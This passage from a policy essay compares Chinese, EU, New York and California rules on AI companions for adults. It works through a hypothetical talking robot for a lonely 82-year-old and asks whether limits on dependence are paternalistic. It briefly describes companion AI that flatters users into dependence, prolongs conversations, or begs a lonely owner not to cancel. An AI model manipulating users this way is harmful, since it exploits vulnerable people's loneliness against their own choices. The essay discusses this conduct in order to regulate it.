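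China goes furthest in addressing dependence among adults, with interim measures on humanlike AI services that the law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full into Japanese (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The measures forbid providers from flattering users to the point of inducing dependence, or from making it a goal of the service to replace human contact. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that the replies come from AI. When a user asks to leave, including by voice, the provider must stop and not prolong the conversation. In a crisis that threatens someone's life, it must contact a guardian or emergency contact.

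The measures encourage companionship for older people and require providers to guide older users towards healthy use. Providers may not offer virtual relatives to minors but may offer them to adults, so a doll like Hyodol, which plays an older person's grandchild, could still be legal. Fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the maximum as about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

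The measures cover emotional support delivered through sound, although they don't mention robots. Duan and colleagues say that a lifelike robot for older people would also raise issues under separate rules on ethics review, virtual humans and robot safety. They doubt that a body always makes dependence more likely, because people can imagine more about a companion they cannot see. They think the main new risks are physical accidents and constant sensing in the home.

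The EU has no law specifically on companions. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting a weakness due to age or disability. The ban could apply to a robot that begged a lonely owner not to cancel, but someone would have to prove the harm. From August 2030, a separate toy safety regulation will require manufacturers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health.

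### A robot from a public agency

Suppose a public agency in New York gives a talking robot to an 82-year-old woman who lives alone. The agency pays a monthly fee, and the manufacturer runs the software. The robot remembers what she tells it, asks about her mood and chats about her family, so it meets all three parts of New York's test.

The manufacturer is the "operator" and has most of the duties. New York General Business Law's *Notifications* (2025) requires it to tell the user, in speech or writing, that she is not communicating with a human. It must do this at the start of an interaction, though this is required at most once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. Interactions will rarely last that long. New York General Business Law's *Prohibitions and requirements* also requires it to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis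 service.

The agency probably isn't an operator, because the definition lists people, partnerships, associations, firms and business entities, but not public bodies. The agency's responsibilities would come instead from its contract and the general law on public services.

If she becomes so dependent on the robot that she stops going to her weekly lunch club, the manufacturer has not broken the companion law, which imposes no duty to prevent dependence. The state attorney general enforces the law, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, but could act only if the notices or the crisis protocol were missing. She herself might claim that the robot's design was defective. Duan and colleagues describe a federal case in Florida in which the court let a similar argument against Character.AI proceed, but she would still have to prove that the design had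 harmed her.

California would give her a right to sue over violations, but as an adult she would have no right to protection from dependence. SB 1119 could still affect her robot, because from July 2027 a company that does not determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone. Her robot's memory would then be off until the company knew she was an adult, and the company would have to take steps to stop the robot from encouraging her to rely on it for comfort.

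In China, the manufacturer would have to guide her towards healthy use and respond to signs of dependence. The agency's duties are less clear. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for not making clear whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They would also consider mental condition, not just age, when deciding who needs extra protection, which would help to distinguish an alert 82-year-old from a 65-year-old with dementia. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, expressly includes public authorities among those who can "deploy" a system, although the provider must design the disclosure.

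She could lose her robot if the manufacturer fails or the agency stops paying. New York's companion law requires no notice in either case. China's requires a provider to give notice when it ends a service, but that may not help her if only her agency withdraws and the service continues for other customers.

The contract is therefore her best protection. It could require six months' notice, a copy of her robot's memory and the release of the server software if the manufacturer fails. It could also set aside money to keep the servers running. At the illustrative costs used earlier, 23 minutes of conversation a day and basic support cost $28.70 a month per robot. Running 900 robots for six months would cost about $155,000, plus wages for the engineers who maintained the system.

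The agency should also name someone to visit her before the robot arrives, after a few months and when it is taken away. The manufacturer can see how often she talks to the robot, but only a person who knows her is likely to notice that she has stopped going to lunch.

### Whether the limits are paternalistic

An adult may reasonably prefer an evening with a robot to an evening alone. People watch television for hours without a message telling them to stop, and someone with few visitors may resent an official who decides that her comfort is unhealthy. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts American and Chinese approaches to regulating attachment to AI. American law mostly leaves users to decide how close to get to an AI and intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable and were meant to protect their relationships with other people.

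Even efforts to protect children have met this objection. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier chatbot bill in 2025, he wrote that he wanted protection that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to a California Legislature analysis. He signed the toy ban a year later.

The objection is strong against compulsory time limits for adults. The French experiment found harm on average, but an average cannot show that a particular widow would be better off without such conversations. People can still misjudge how these conversations affect them, so the best response is to tell them about the risk and let them set their own limits. Those who cannot judge the risk or remember what they chose should get more help.

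The objection is much weaker against the other measures. A robot that lets its owner end a conversation can still keep her company for as long as she wants, and a rule against emotional pleas to stay protects her choice to leave. Notice periods and server software protect the comfort by making it less likely that a company will take it away without warning.
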